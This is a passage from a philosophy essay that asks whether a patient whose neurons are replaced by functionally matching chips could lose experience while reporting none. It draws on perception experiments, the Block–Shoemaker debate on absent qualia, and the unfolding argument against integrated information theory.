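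*How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) reviews the evidence that people are overconfident about what they see at the edges of vision. In one experiment, people judged the tilt of a striped patch away from the centre of gaze, shown either alone or crowded by two others. When they got the tilt wrong, they were more confident if the patch was crowded, even though they then had less information about its tilt. Beatson and colleagues object that the experiment didn't compare peripheral with central vision, so it can't show that overconfidence is worse at the edges. They suspect that overconfidence only partly explains why peripheral vision feels rich, and that the visual system also extends outwards what it finds at the centre of gaze and uses prior knowledge to fill in what is missing.

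Two of the original researchers took part in a small follow-up, *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026). Twelve people studied five scenes in virtual reality. Each then had one trial in which they turned their head towards part of a familiar scene that was grey outside a central circle. Just before turning, six of them saw the preceding part of the scene and the other six saw a plain grey image. Two people in the first group noticed the missing colour and nobody in the second group did. If two of the twelve were going to notice anyway, both would be in the first group 23% of the time by chance, so this is very weak evidence. The result also fits poorly with the idea that memory fills in missing colour, because a familiar scene should then make the loss harder to notice.

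On the second reading, these experiments are a real problem for Chalmers, because healthy people would then routinely believe they were having colour experiences that they weren't having. Joe's mistake is in the same direction but much larger. The replacement patient is looking straight at the red card, whereas Cohen's participants always had full colour within 4 degrees of where they were looking. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people can be wrong about their experience of an object they are looking straight at.

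### Changes too slow to see

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, asked people to search photographs for a change. In one set of pictures an object, such as a chimney, appeared or disappeared, and in another something changed colour. For some viewers the change was spread smoothly over 12 seconds, and for others it happened during a quarter-second blank. Others saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what the experimenters might alter. Each of these groups had 11 to 13 people. To check how visible the changes were, the experimenters showed them happening instantly to nine other people.

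| | Object appears or disappears | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instant change | 97% found | 92% found |
| Gradual change over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Change during a blank | 57% | 41% |
| Guess from one picture | 16% | 20% |

Viewers who knew that something was changing and were looking for it missed more than two-thirds of the gradual colour changes. Most of the changes were small, covering about 2% of the picture on average, but the larger ones were no easier to find.

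More recent experiments have produced the effect with larger changes. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (2024), Frey, Koenig and colleagues showed people a 20-second video in which a large area in the middle of the scene changed colour over 16 seconds. They then covered the area and asked whether a comparison picture matched what had been there just before. People who missed the change had a detailed memory of the area's recent colours, which was easily overwritten, and a longer-lasting memory that was too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change. Even if they had compared the two memories, they would probably not have realised that anything had changed.

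This helps to separate the three readings. If the brain had kept supplying the old colour, we would expect the detailed memory to match the start of the video. It matched the more recent colours, which suggests that experience kept up with the picture, assuming this kind of memory reflects experience. The second reading may hold for parts of a picture that a viewer hadn't attended to. But for a large area in the middle of the scene, the most natural description is that people's experience changed and they didn't notice.

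Failing to notice a change differs from being wrong about one's present experience. Someone who misses the fading chimney and then looks at the roof will correctly say that there is no chimney. Like the person with Chalmers's switch, she fails only at comparing her present experience with her memory. Joe's mistake involves no such comparison, so we can learn little about him from the experiments on gradual change.

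Schneider expects that patients in her chip test would probably notice losing part of their visual field. This is much more likely to be true of a sudden loss than of one spread over many small steps. If imperfect chips gradually weakened a patient's colour vision, she might keep saying that nothing had changed because each step was so small. Surgeons would be more likely to detect such a loss if they made the replacement all at once, or if they asked the patient to match colours rather than remember them.

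### Experience beyond access

Ned Block and Victor Lamme propose a different mismatch between healthy people's experience and their judgements. They think people experience more than they can access (use in reasoning, memory and report). This could happen if, as Lamme holds, activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience.

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist George Sperling's 1960 experiments. He flashed a grid of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People felt that they had seen more than they could report, but could name only about four letters. In another condition, a high, middle or low tone played just after the letters disappeared and signalled which row to report. People could then name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they couldn't know in advance which row it would be, they must have had about nine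 of the twelve letters available when the tone sounded. Block concludes that they experienced nearly all the letters in detail, but that most of the letters faded before they could report them.

The main reply is that the tone shows what information the visual system held, not what people experienced. Perhaps they experienced a grid of letters without experiencing which letters most of them were, and the tone then made one row definite. This is close to Daniel Dennett's general view, as Beatson and colleagues summarise it, that we suppose detail was already in our experience because we can get it whenever we look for it. *Demystifying visual awareness* takes a position between the two, proposing that the visual system encodes a lot of information even away from the centre of gaze, but that people can make only fairly simple decisions with it. They therefore prepare to pick out some things,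 and miss others as a result.

Partial report can't decide between Block and his critics, because both predict that people will report three letters out of four. Related experiments have tested whether people can take in the variety of colours among letters they aren't attending to without doing worse at their main task, as some supporters of rich experience have claimed. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* presents evidence that they can't do this at the edges of vision, where most of the dispute lies. But how well people perform is again a fact about what they can do, and someone who believes in experience beyond access can say that the experience was there anyway.

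On Block's view, Sperling's participants had more experience than they could describe in detail, and they were right when they said that they had seen more letters than they could name. Joe has much less experience than he says he has, so Block could be right without Chalmers's premise being false. Dennett's view fits Joe's kind of mistake better, since it implies that people overrate how rich their experience is. But it conflicts with the idea that Joe's experience could fade while everything functional stayed the same, because Dennett thinks there is nothing more to experience than what it does.

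Block and Lamme do give Joe's defenders a reason to think that experience and judgement depend on different processes. If so, it is less surprising that damage, or a change of material, could affect one and not the other. But this separation would help Joe only if experience could disappear while every signal in the brain stayed the same. Lamme's theory doesn't imply that, because it ties visual experience to signals passing between visual areas, and matching chips preserve those signals.

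### What exposes the mistake

In all these cases, somebody tested what the person could do and found that they had missed something. The woman with Anton's syndrome walked into objects. Cohen's participants failed to mention a loss of colour that the computer had recorded, and Simons's participants clicked on the wrong part of a photograph. Sperling also found the extra letters because the tone changed which letters people could name.

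None of these tests would detect the replacement patient's loss of experience. Suppose surgeons have replaced half her neurons with matching chips, and she has lost almost all experience of colour. In Cohen's headset, she would be as likely to miss the grey edges as she was before the operation. If the surgeons switched the colour on and off, she would say that the difference was obvious and that she couldn't believe she had missed it. She would notice the fading chimney as often as before and name about three out of four of Sperling's letters, and she wouldn't walk into furniture.

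The human cases give little support to the possibility of fading experience, because each involves a failure of function that explains the mistake, such as missing signals, attention directed elsewhere or a memory that was too coarse. If Joe is wrong about his experience, he is wrong without any such failure. The cases show that awake, sensible people can be wrong about their experience, but not that someone could be wrong about it when nothing in their functioning had changed.

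These experiments weaken Chalmers's premise in its broadest form. If people overestimate how much colour they see at the edges of their vision, a healthy person can be mistaken about a large part of her visual experience for most of her life. The premise should therefore cover only what people are attending to and can check by looking again. That version is still enough for Chalmers's purposes, because Joe is meant to be wrong about uniforms he is staring at and a headache he is complaining about. None of the experiments found healthy people making mistakes like those.

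The same dependence on tests of function also limits what Chalmers can infer from the cases known so far. People have caught mistakes about experience only when the mistakes affected what someone could do. If some people with ordinary brains had much fainter experiences than they believed, with no effect on anything they did, no doctor or psychologist would have found them. So the lack of any known examples is about as probable if there are many such people as if there are none.

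## Whether experience causes the report, and whether the subject would know

When a healthy person says "I see red", the obvious explanation is that her experience of red causes her to say it. If the patient's experience causes her reports in the same way, they should change when the experience is lost. This reply denies that chips could match the patient's neurons even if her experience were gone.

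Even if experience causes the patient's words, as the reply claims, we still have to ask whether something without experience could take over and produce the same words. Suppose mains power lights a hospital ward, and a generator takes over the instant the mains fail. The mains caused the light all morning, but the fact that the lights are still on doesn't show that the mains are still working, because the generator would keep them on if the mains had failed.

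### Four views of what makes her say "red"

Functionalists identify an experience with a state defined by its causes and effects. Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, sketches a possible definition of this kind for pain. Tissue damage tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause a desire to be rid of it and movements that shield the injured part. Experiencing red would be the state with the corresponding causes and effects when someone looks at a red card. On this view, matching chips preserve the state because they preserve all its causes and effects, so the patient can't lose her experience, and it still causes her to say "bright red" as it did before the operation.

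Chalmers also expects her to keep her experience, but he attributes this to a natural law and does not identify the experience with a functional state. His view, which he calls nonreductive functionalism, leaves open what makes her say "red".

Some physicalists identify experience with a biological state. *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) uses the standard example, "Pain is the firing of C-fibers" (C-fibers are a kind of nerve fibre). On this view, experience physically causes the report, because the firing of some neurons makes others fire and eventually moves the tongue. After the operation, the chips move the tongue instead, so the subject gives the same report without the experience.

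Knowing every signal that leads to the patient's words wouldn't settle which of these views is right. As Udell and Schwitzgebel explain in discussing the AI Consciousness Test, a neuroscientist could explain a healthy person's answers without mentioning consciousness. That explanation doesn't compete with one that cites the person's consciousness if the processes it describes give rise to that consciousness. They compete only if those processes could occur without consciousness. Functionalists think the processes in the patient's chips couldn't occur without it, while biological identity theorists think they could.

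Epiphenomenalists hold that brains produce experience but experience has no effects. Block compares this to the colour of the wires inside a sealed computer, which nobody outside can find out because it makes no difference to how the computer works. On this view, the patient's experience never made her say anything, even when she had all her neurons. Whether she loses it depends on whether the laws of nature link experience to organisation or to neurons, and epiphenomenalists can disagree about that.

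Interactionists hold that experience belongs to a non-physical mind that acts on the brain. If they are right, some of the patient's neurons fire when the physical signals reaching them are not enough to make them fire. A chip that copied only a neuron's response to physical signals would leave out the mind's effect, so her speech should go wrong.

| View | What makes her say "red" before the operation | What makes her say it afterwards | Does she still experience red? |
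|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Her experience | Her experience | Yes |
| Identity with a biological state | Her experience | The chips | No |
| Epiphenomenalism | Her neurons | The chips | Depends on the laws linking brains to experience |
| Interactionism | Her mind, acting on her neurons | Her mind, if it can act on chips; otherwise her words should change | Yes, if her mind can act on chips |

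The natural reply is correct if functionalism is true, because then anything that plays the causal role of experience is experience. It is also correct on an interactionist view that allows no substitute for the mind. It fails if biological identity theory or epiphenomenalism is true. But her unchanged reports can't show whether functionalism is true, because supporters of both those theories also expect matching chips to produce the same reports.

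### What success would show about a non-physical mind

A successful replacement would be evidence against interactionism if the engineers matched the chips to neurons in a dish, where presumably no mind is acting on them. If they instead defined a matching chip as one that does whatever the neuron would have done in the patient's head, that might include the effects of her mind. Suppose they make chips that respond to every physical signal as the neurons in the dish do, and then install them in the patient. If neurons in a living head respond only to physical signals, she will go on talking normally. If her mind has also been affecting them, the chips will not reproduce that effect.

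Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives functionalism a probability of 0.4, biological identity 0.3, epiphenomenalism 0.1 and interactionism 0.2. She thinks the operation has a 0.9 chance of going smoothly if interactionism is false and a 0.1 chance if it is true. If it goes smoothly, her probability for interactionism should fall to about 0.03. Functionalism rises to 0.49 and biological identity to 0.36, but the ratio between them is still four to three. She now has good evidence against interactionism, but the result doesn't help her choose between functionalism and biological identity, which disagree about whether the patient still sees red.

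An interactionist could explain the replacement's success by saying that minds act on silicon as readily as on neurons, in which case the patient keeps her experience. Or perhaps the mind's effects follow so regularly from the brain's signals that engineers could work out the pattern from recordings and program it into the chips. The chips would then produce those effects without the mind. So success counts most heavily against a mind whose influence can't be predicted from any physical signal and can't reach the chips. Researchers could look for that kind of influence without replacing any neurons, by recording neurons in a living brain and checking whether they ever do something that the signals reaching them don't explain.

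### Shoemaker's argument that nobody could know

If something without experience could take over the work of experience unnoticed, how does anybody know that this hasn't been the situation all along? The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker thought that nobody could know, and concluded that such a takeover is impossible. Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, was answering a paper by Block and Jerry Fodor, who had suggested that two states might have the same causes and effects although only one of them felt like anything. His argument is about pain:

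1. Pain tends to cause the belief that one feels a certain way, as well as the belief that one's body is injured and behaviour such as groaning.
2. A state with all the causes and effects of pain would tend to cause the same beliefs and behaviour.
3. So if such a state could exist without feeling like anything, the way pain feels would make no difference to what it causes.
4. Nobody can know about a feature of a mental state that makes no difference to what the state causes.
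5. People do know how their pains feel.
6. Therefore no state could have all the causes and effects of pain without feeling like anything.

The fourth premise is a causal theory of knowledge. Shoemaker describes introspection as the link between a person's mental states and her beliefs about them. If the feeling of a pain doesn't affect those beliefs, introspection can't detect it. He asks what right we would then have to reject the suggestion that we have never felt anything.

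A brain scan wouldn't show whether someone is in real pain. It might show that the person lacks a brain state others have when they say they are in pain. But we could treat that brain state as a sign of real pain only if we already knew that those other people were in real pain, and according to Shoemaker, our only evidence for that is their behaviour and introspection.

Shoemaker adds that if feelings had no effects, we couldn't even refer to them, assuming that a word has to be causally connected to what it names. He denies relying on verificationism, the doctrine that a claim is meaningless unless someone could check it. He assumes only that when people talk about how they feel, they are talking about something they can know.

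If Shoemaker's argument works, it proves more than Chalmers's argument about Joe, which shows only that the patient would be very unlikely to lose her experience. Shoemaker concludes that it is logically impossible for her to lose all experience while her functioning stays the same. The card might still look different to her, because Shoemaker accepts that colours might look different to two people with nothing in their behaviour to show it.

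In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, Chalmers describes Shoemaker's view as a mixed position. On this view, someone who knew all the physical facts could work out whether a creature was conscious and which of its experiences were alike, but not exactly what those experiences were like. Chalmers thinks the likeness between experiences depends only on their intrinsic nature, and he rejects the idea that it can be defined by their effects.

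### Block's reply

Block rejects the third step, though he doesn't object to the causal theory of knowledge or doubt that people know how their pains feel. He calls a state that functions like pain but has no feeling "ersatz pain". He argues that even if some strange system could have it, the way our own pains feel could still be crucial to what they cause.

The system he describes has a body like yours, but its head is hollow. Inside are a little man, a bank of lights connected to the sense organs, a console of buttons connected to the muscles, and an enormous table that lists all your possible states. The man writes the number of your current state on a blackboard. When the lights show an input, he finds the entry for that state and input, writes down the new state, and presses the buttons listed. The body then behaves exactly as you would. If a headache would make you call for aspirin,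 the body calls for aspirin too, but the man pressing the buttons needn't be in pain or understand English.

Block considers what would follow if the system's pains were ersatz, without claiming to prove that ersatz pain is possible. The system seems to lack thoughts as much as feelings, and he says that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. He compares your brain to a hydraulic computer, which works by moving fluid. An electrical device might have the same functional organisation without any fluid, but that wouldn't show that the fluid makes no difference in the hydraulic one. Similarly, the spring matters in a mousetrap that has one, even though other mousetraps work without springs.

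Block traces the mistake to an ambiguity. To say that the feeling of your pain "makes no difference" to what it causes could mean either of two things:

- Your pain could lose its feeling and still cause everything it causes now.
- Some other state, without any feeling, could cause everything your pain causes.

The possibility of ersatz pain implies only that another state, one without feeling, could have the same effects as pain. Shoemaker's causal theory of knowledge is plausible if "makes no difference" means that your own pain could lose its feeling without any change in its effects. But if it means only that a substitute is possible, Block says, the fourth premise begs the question. He says a functionalist might miss the ambiguity because, for a functionalist, two states with the same causes and effects are the same state, so the two claims are equivalent.

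In *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, his 1981 reply to Block, Shoemaker says that if a state without feeling could be functionally equivalent to pain, functionalism fails as a general philosophy of mind. Block agrees, and says that even his modest claim that some strange system could have ersatz pain is enough to show that pain isn't a functional state.

Block seems right about the third step, but the mousetrap example doesn't rebut another argument in Shoemaker's 1975 paper. It argues that if behaviour and introspection are good enough evidence that ordinary people have feelings, they must be good enough for anyone functionally like us. The best reply uses Shoemaker's own theory of knowledge. If pain has to help cause a belief for the belief to be knowledge, then a person in pain can know that she is in pain, while the body run by the little man has a matching belief that isn't knowledge.

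This answer works better for ordinary people than for the patient. Someone who looks at a red card normally knows that it is there, even though a perfect hologram would have convinced her just as well. But if she learns that half the cards in the building are holograms, she can no longer claim to know that this one is real. Most people have no reason to suspect that their pains are fake, but the patient has reason to wonder because she knows what the surgeons have put in her head.

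The patient might protest that the doctor has no better proof of his own experience. *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) defends the "goose-gander thesis", that every problem for experience in machines is equally a problem for experience in humans. The bare possibility of never having felt anything applies to the doctor as much as to the patient. But only the patient's neurons have been replaced, and biological identity theorists think this matters. Treating the two alike assumes that those theorists are wrong.

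### Having the operation yourself

Block's reply doesn't help epiphenomenalists, because they accept that our own pains would have the same effects without the feeling. If epiphenomenalists want to say that people know how they feel, they have to reject the causal theory of knowledge and explain this knowledge in some other way. People often propose that anyone who wants to know whether silicon supports experience should try it, and this proposal may rest on a similar idea. Somebody might grant that the rest of us would learn nothing from Chalmers's report if he tried the switch on himself, and still think that he would find out.

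According to one account, the patient could find out whether he had lost experience because experience is itself part of a person's evidence. He would be directly aware of redness and wouldn't have to infer it from its effects on his beliefs. Udell and Schwitzgebel list Chalmers's 2003 paper *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* among works according to which a properly formed introspective judgement contains the experience it is about. If the patient's experience of red disappeared, he could no longer form that judgement, even though he would use the same words.

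On this account, the patient and the doctor have different evidence. The doctor has only the patient's words, which are equally likely whether or not she has lost her experience. If she still has it, she also has the experience itself as evidence, which she could not have if she had lost it. So she could be certain that she was conscious while he was right to stay at 0.6. Similarly, a person who is awake may know that she is awake, even though a dreamer can be just as sure of it.

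Critics can object that the extra evidence makes no difference to the judgement. On a functional view of judgement, Schwitzgebel's thirsty patient would be exactly as confident without any experience of thirst. We normally expect that a person could have reached a different conclusion without the evidence.

A defender can reply that without the experience, the subject would be equally confident but less justified. This reply is hard to dismiss, because we don't usually think a dreamer's confidence stops people who are awake from knowing they are awake. Whether it is correct depends on what justifies a belief, and we can't learn that from the operation.

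### Why "the same as before" is harder to know

Suppose the defender is right and the patient can know for certain that she is having an experience. Her report to the doctor, however, is that the card looks the same as before. Her present experience can be part of that judgement, but she has only a memory of her earlier experience, and that memory would be the same whatever had happened to her experience.

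If all her experiences have faded, the red she pictures when she remembers yesterday's card may be as pale as the red she sees now, in which case comparing the two would not reveal the change. Even if her memory were still vivid and only her experience of the card had faded, she would judge that they matched, because that judgement depends on the same signals as before.

This problem arises even if she makes no explicit comparison. When she says the card looks "bright", she is classing her experience with others she learned to call bright. Joe can be wrong that his experience is a bright red one even if he is right that he is having *this* experience. So Joe may still be possible even if a judgement can contain the experience it is about.

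In *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, Shoemaker calls the character of an experience "self-intimating", meaning that an experience can't have that character unless the subject becomes aware of it, at least if she reflects. This principle would rule out Joe's case. If his experience had faded to a tepid pink, he would have to become aware of a tepid pink when he thought about it. On a functional view of awareness, his parts make that awareness impossible, so his experience can't have faded to pink.

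The principle implies that a person who has an experience will be aware of it, but not that a person who believes she has an experience has it. A patient who had lost all her experience would have none to be aware of, so her case is consistent with the principle. Shoemaker meant his argument about pain to exclude that case.

In the 1975 paper, Shoemaker also relies on memory. He says that if the colours a person experienced were suddenly exchanged for others, introspection and memory together would reveal it, and she could tell other people. An animal trained to respond to certain colours might begin responding to the wrong ones and be surprised when it didn't get its usual reward. These are sensible tests of a change that leaves memory alone, but after an exact replacement the animal would go on choosing the right colours, whatever they now looked like to it. Shoemaker would say they must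 look the same, because he thinks the idea of an undetectable change within one subject is incoherent.

This is hard to reconcile with Shoemaker's view that colours might look different to two people although nothing in their behaviour shows it. Suppose the patient and her neighbour have the same functional organisation, but red things look to her the way green things look to him. Surgeons replace her parts with copies of his, one at a time, including the parts that store her memories. She notices nothing and ends up with a brain like his. If red things now look to her as they do to him, her experience has changed in a way she can't detect. If they don't, two people with the same kind of brain, in the same state, have different experiences. Shoemaker could avoid the problem by saying colours can't look different to two people with exactly the same functional organisation, but then he would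 have to give up the possibility of an inverted spectrum in the case that matters most for functionalism.

### What a survivor could tell anyone

If the patient wakes up with no neurons left and is in fact conscious, she knows that she is having an experience now, provided that experience is part of her evidence. But she can't know from introspection and memory that it is as rich as it used to be. For that, she needs some general reason to think that experience accompanies functional organisation, and the doctor could have the same reason without undergoing the surgery.

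When the patient tells the doctor that she is conscious, he can't learn from this that she is, even if she knows it herself, because she would have said so whether or not she was conscious. If the doctor then had the operation himself, and silicon does support experience, he might discover that he was conscious too. But neither could learn from the other's words that the other was conscious.

The patient would also be unable to pass the answer on to her later self. If she tries the chips for an hour and the surgeons then put her neurons back with her new memories intact, she will remember vivid colours and sounds whether or not she experienced them. So the trial doesn't help her decide whether to have the chips permanently.

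She could instead decide during the hour, when any experience she had would itself be evidence. If she decided then to keep the chips, and silicon does support experience, she would have good grounds for thinking that she still had experience. But with matching chips, she would have made the same decision even if silicon didn't support experience.

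## Whether a theory of consciousness could decide where reports cannot

The doctor can't tell from the patient's words whether she still experiences red, but he might be able to tell using a theory of consciousness. Researchers could test theories on people with ordinary brains, whose reports nearly everyone trusts, and then apply the best one to her.

Many experiments can be used to test theories of consciousness. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a standard experiment in which people are shown a brief arrow and then a second arrow that can mask it. They report seeing the first arrow if the gap between the two is long, but not if it is short enough, although even then they respond faster when both arrows point the same way. A theory should explain why people experience the first arrow in one case and not in the other.

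### Two theories that fit everyone with neurons

On one toy theory, the *function theory*, a person experiences something when her brain makes information about it widely available for memory, reasoning and speech, whatever the brain's parts are made of. A second, the *living-cell theory*, is the same except that living cells must make the information available.

| Subject | Report | Function theory predicts | Living-cell theory predicts |
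|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person, long gap between arrows | "I saw the first arrow" | Experience of it | Experience of it |
| Ordinary person, short gap | "I didn't see it" | No experience of it | No experience of it |
| Ordinary person in dreamless sleep | None | No experience | No experience |
| Patient after the last swap, looking at the card | "Bright red" | Experience of red | No experience |

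Both theories make the same predictions about ordinary people, including their brain scans, because living cells carry out all the functions in an ordinary brain. Any result from an experiment on ordinary people is therefore equally likely under both theories, so more of these experiments would not favor either one.

To test the theories against each other, researchers would have to replace the living cells while preserving their function. But preserving the function also preserves the reports, so both theories predict the same reports.

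### Copying a loop without a loop

Scientists' own theories are less crude than these, but some have a similar problem. According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual areas is unconscious, and experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) measures consciousness with a number, Φ. As Doerig and colleagues describe it, Φ is above zero in any network with feedback and zero in any *feedforward* network, where signals travel only forwards. On this theory, a feedforward network therefore has no experience, whatever it does.

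Doerig and colleagues call these causal structure theories and argue that no experiment can support them, because a feedforward network can do anything that a network with feedback can. They rely on theorems showing that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like. In a small example with a fixed number of steps, the two networks match exactly.

Suppose we rewire the three-part system that played "I still see red". The sensor R is still on when red light is in front of it. The speech unit now plays "I have seen red" if R or M is on, and M stores whether the speech unit was playing a moment earlier. The speech unit and M form a loop, so once the sentence has started, it repeats forever.

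The copy has two storage cells, D1 and D2, in place of M. D1 stores the value R had a moment earlier, and D2 stores the value D1 had a moment earlier. The speech unit plays the sentence if R, D1 or D2 is on. All the storage cells start at 0. If there is red light only at the first moment, this happens:

| Moment | R | M | Speech unit, with loop | D1 | D2 | Speech unit, without loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
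| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs agree for three moments, and would do so for any pattern of light. At the third moment, for instance, each system plays the sentence if R was on at any of the three. At the fourth moment the copy stops playing the sentence, because it no longer stores what happened at the first. A third cell would fix this, and each further moment would need another cell.

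To make a feedforward copy of a larger network, we can build a new set of all its units for each time step and have each set pass its signals to the next. Copying a brain for eighty years, at a thousand steps a second, would take about 2.5 trillion sets, and nobody will build that many. Doerig and colleagues accept that feedforward copies are usually impractical, but say the argument needs only the mathematical fact that such copies exist. They add that researchers have built programs that play Atari games at a superhuman level, some with feedback and some without. *Time consciousness* traces much of the dispute to the assumption that a system's activity divides into discrete moments.

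The main example is close to the patient's operation. Surgeons replace the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that has the same inputs and outputs. She still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears. If a causal structure theory implies that she now hears nothing, no report will ever confirm it.

Engineers could also make Φ as high as they like without changing a feedforward network's output. They would add a device full of loops, followed by a feedforward part that undoes the device's effects on the signals. Doerig and colleagues argue that, with the right device, IIT implies a network could report seeing a cat while experiencing the smell of ham.

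"The Unfolding Argument" (Doerig et al., 2019) concludes that causal structure theories of consciousness are either false or outside science. If feedforward copies of recurrent networks can be conscious, the theories are false. If the copies can't be conscious, nobody could find this out, because they give the same reports as the originals, and we can't use brain activity to decide who is conscious before we know how consciousness depends on it.

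Calling IIT "outside science" seems too strong, because we can test it on humans. Researchers have found that a practical stand-in for Φ is low in coma, intermediate in minimally conscious patients and highest in people who are awake. The opposite result would have counted against IIT. But Doerig and colleagues argue that brains use loops to save space and energy, so a busy, wakeful brain has a high Φ whether or not Φ has anything to do with experience. Tests like this one therefore don't favour IIT over a function theory.

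### What integrated information theory implies about the patient

Under IIT, what happens to the patient's experience depends on how the surgeons replace her neurons. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that a silicon chip could in principle have the same causal structure as a network of neurons, and that under IIT both would then have the same consciousness. So if each chip affects its neighbours as its neuron did and the wiring stays the same, the patient may keep all her experience. The definition of a matching chip doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't specify what goes on inside the chip.

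If the surgeons instead replaced her brain with an ordinary computer that simulated every neuron, the verdict would be different. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch compare this to simulating a giant star, which doesn't make space bend around the computer. The computer itself is a physical system, but because each of its circuits connects to only a few others, Tononi and Koch suspect it would break up into many tiny systems with low Φ, none anything like the patient. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* extends this conclusion to typical computers, however closely their behaviour resembles ours, provided that evidence from human brains supports the theory.

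Chalmers would disagree about the computer if the simulation kept the brain's functional organisation. But he and a supporter of IIT could agree that the patient with one chip per neuron still sees red, while someone who believes the living-cell theory would deny it.

### Changing the prediction and keeping the report

Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue in *Falsification and consciousness* that the problem also affects theories that aren't about loops. They divide the data from an experiment into two parts. The experimenter infers what the subject is experiencing from the *inference data*, usually a report, and applies the theory to the *prediction data*, usually brain measurements, to predict the experience. A result counts against the theory if the inferred experience isn't among those the theory predicts.

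Kleiner and Hoel use the term "substitution" for replacing the subject with another system that gives the same report but differs so much internally that the theory's predictions for the two systems have no experience in common. Because the reports are the same, the experience inferred from them is also the same. That experience can't belong to both predictions, so the theory must conflict with the inference in at least one of the two systems.

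The patient's operation is a substitution under the living-cell theory. Before it, she says "bright red", the doctor infers that she sees red, and the theory predicts that she does. Afterwards, she says the same thing and he infers the same experience, but the theory now predicts that she has no experience.

If the two kinds of data can vary independently, and the theory makes at least some incompatible predictions, there is a substitution for every possible report. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either the theory is false or "every single inference operation is wrong". The second alternative is less serious than it sounds, because their proof finds, for each report, only some system in which theory and inference conflict. A living-cell theorist can say that the inference fails in that system but still works in people, just as we already reject the inference for a tape recorder that plays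 "I see red". The proof shows that the doctor can't both accept the living-cell theory and trust reports from every possible system, but it doesn't show which he should give up.

A theory can avoid the conflict by letting the report determine the prediction. Suppose it implies that someone sees red exactly when she is disposed to say so. No substitution is then possible, but Kleiner and Hoel point out that no experiment could count against the theory either. The theory implies that the patient sees red only because it assumes that anyone disposed to say she sees red does see it.

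Whether functionalist theories can avoid both problems depends on how they define function. Ganesh (2020) argues in *No Substitute for Functionalism* that a very broad class of them allows no substitutions. Doerig and colleagues likewise exempt the theory that consciousness consists in broadcasting information across the brain through a "global workspace", because a feedforward network could broadcast by copying information from each layer to the next. But a giant lookup table could give the same answers too. According to Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, defenders of the unfolding argument have replied that the table also realises a global workspace if we define the workspace by its function. Usher and colleagues object that the table and the workspace follow different procedures, and that a theory that ignores this difference is only about behaviour.

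If the theory does take the procedure into account, the table is a substitution for it. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* generalises this by replacing any program with the shortest one that gives the same outputs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that the procedure matters and defines function by a system's internal organisation, so tables and unfolded networks don't automatically count as equivalent to brains. The table therefore raises the same problem for this kind of functionalism as the feedforward copy does for IIT. The patient doesn't raise that problem, because the chips preserve the organisation. But this isn't evidence for functionalism, because the functionalist and the doctor would be relying on a report that the living-cell theorist also expects.

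Kleiner and Hoel compare this with the study of heat. A physicist can test a theory of temperature by measuring how fast molecules move and separately reading a thermometer, which responds to the temperature. In the usual experiments on consciousness, the brain's physical state determines both the scan and the report, so neither works like the thermometer.

### Testing theories on humans only

Usher and colleagues argue that researchers should build and test theories of consciousness on humans rather than use imaginary copies as evidence. They also argue that a report is good evidence of experience only when the person isn't lying, the path from her experience to her words is intact, and she is like us in the ways that matter, such as brain structure and how her brain processes information.

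On this approach, we can test whether human experience needs feedback without assuming the answer. Researchers could use magnetic pulses to disrupt the feedback loops in a small area of the brain, on themselves or on volunteers, and see whether their experience changes. But a pulse that disrupts the loops also changes the signals that the area sends on. If a volunteer says that a picture vanished, either change could explain it.

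A better test would replace the loops with a feedforward part that sent the same signals. Usher and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their test is still valid for human brains as they are, provided we draw no conclusions about anything else. This restraint, which they call a humility principle, is sensible for a young science, but it does not let the doctor determine whether the patient has lost experience.

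The alternative they describe is to extend the theory to other systems by analogy. The patient's brain has the same organisation as ours but is made of different material, and the doctor wants to know which matters. They suggest that we might test such extensions by implanting structures like the other system's in our own brains. But this would repeat the replacement experiment, and a volunteer with a matching implant would report no change whichever theory was true.

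Usher and colleagues connect this with what Ned Block calls the harder problem of consciousness. Block's example is Commander Data, an android whose functional organisation is like a human's but whose physical parts are quite different. Block thinks we have no rational ground for believing that Data is conscious or that he isn't, because the only creatures we can take as conscious to begin with share our physical make-up. Kleiner and Hoel oppose restricting the evidence so strongly. They say that if we ignored non-human behaviour altogether, we would keep a theory that predicts a complex animal feels nothing even when the animal acts as if in pain.

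### Starting from one's own experience

Other defenders of causal structure theories object that the unfolding argument neglects first-person experience (for example, Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun, *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, 2020). SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) discusses a draft reply by IIT researchers, who say that we could distinguish two systems with the same outputs by studying how reports about consciousness depend on a system's inner mechanisms. The blogger answers that this method still relies on reports and works only if the inner mechanisms affect those reports.

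Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add that researchers can measure first-person experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. They also think IIT undermines itself. Its axioms rest on what people find when they reflect on their experience, but if the theory is true, a system's reports could stay the same whatever it experienced.

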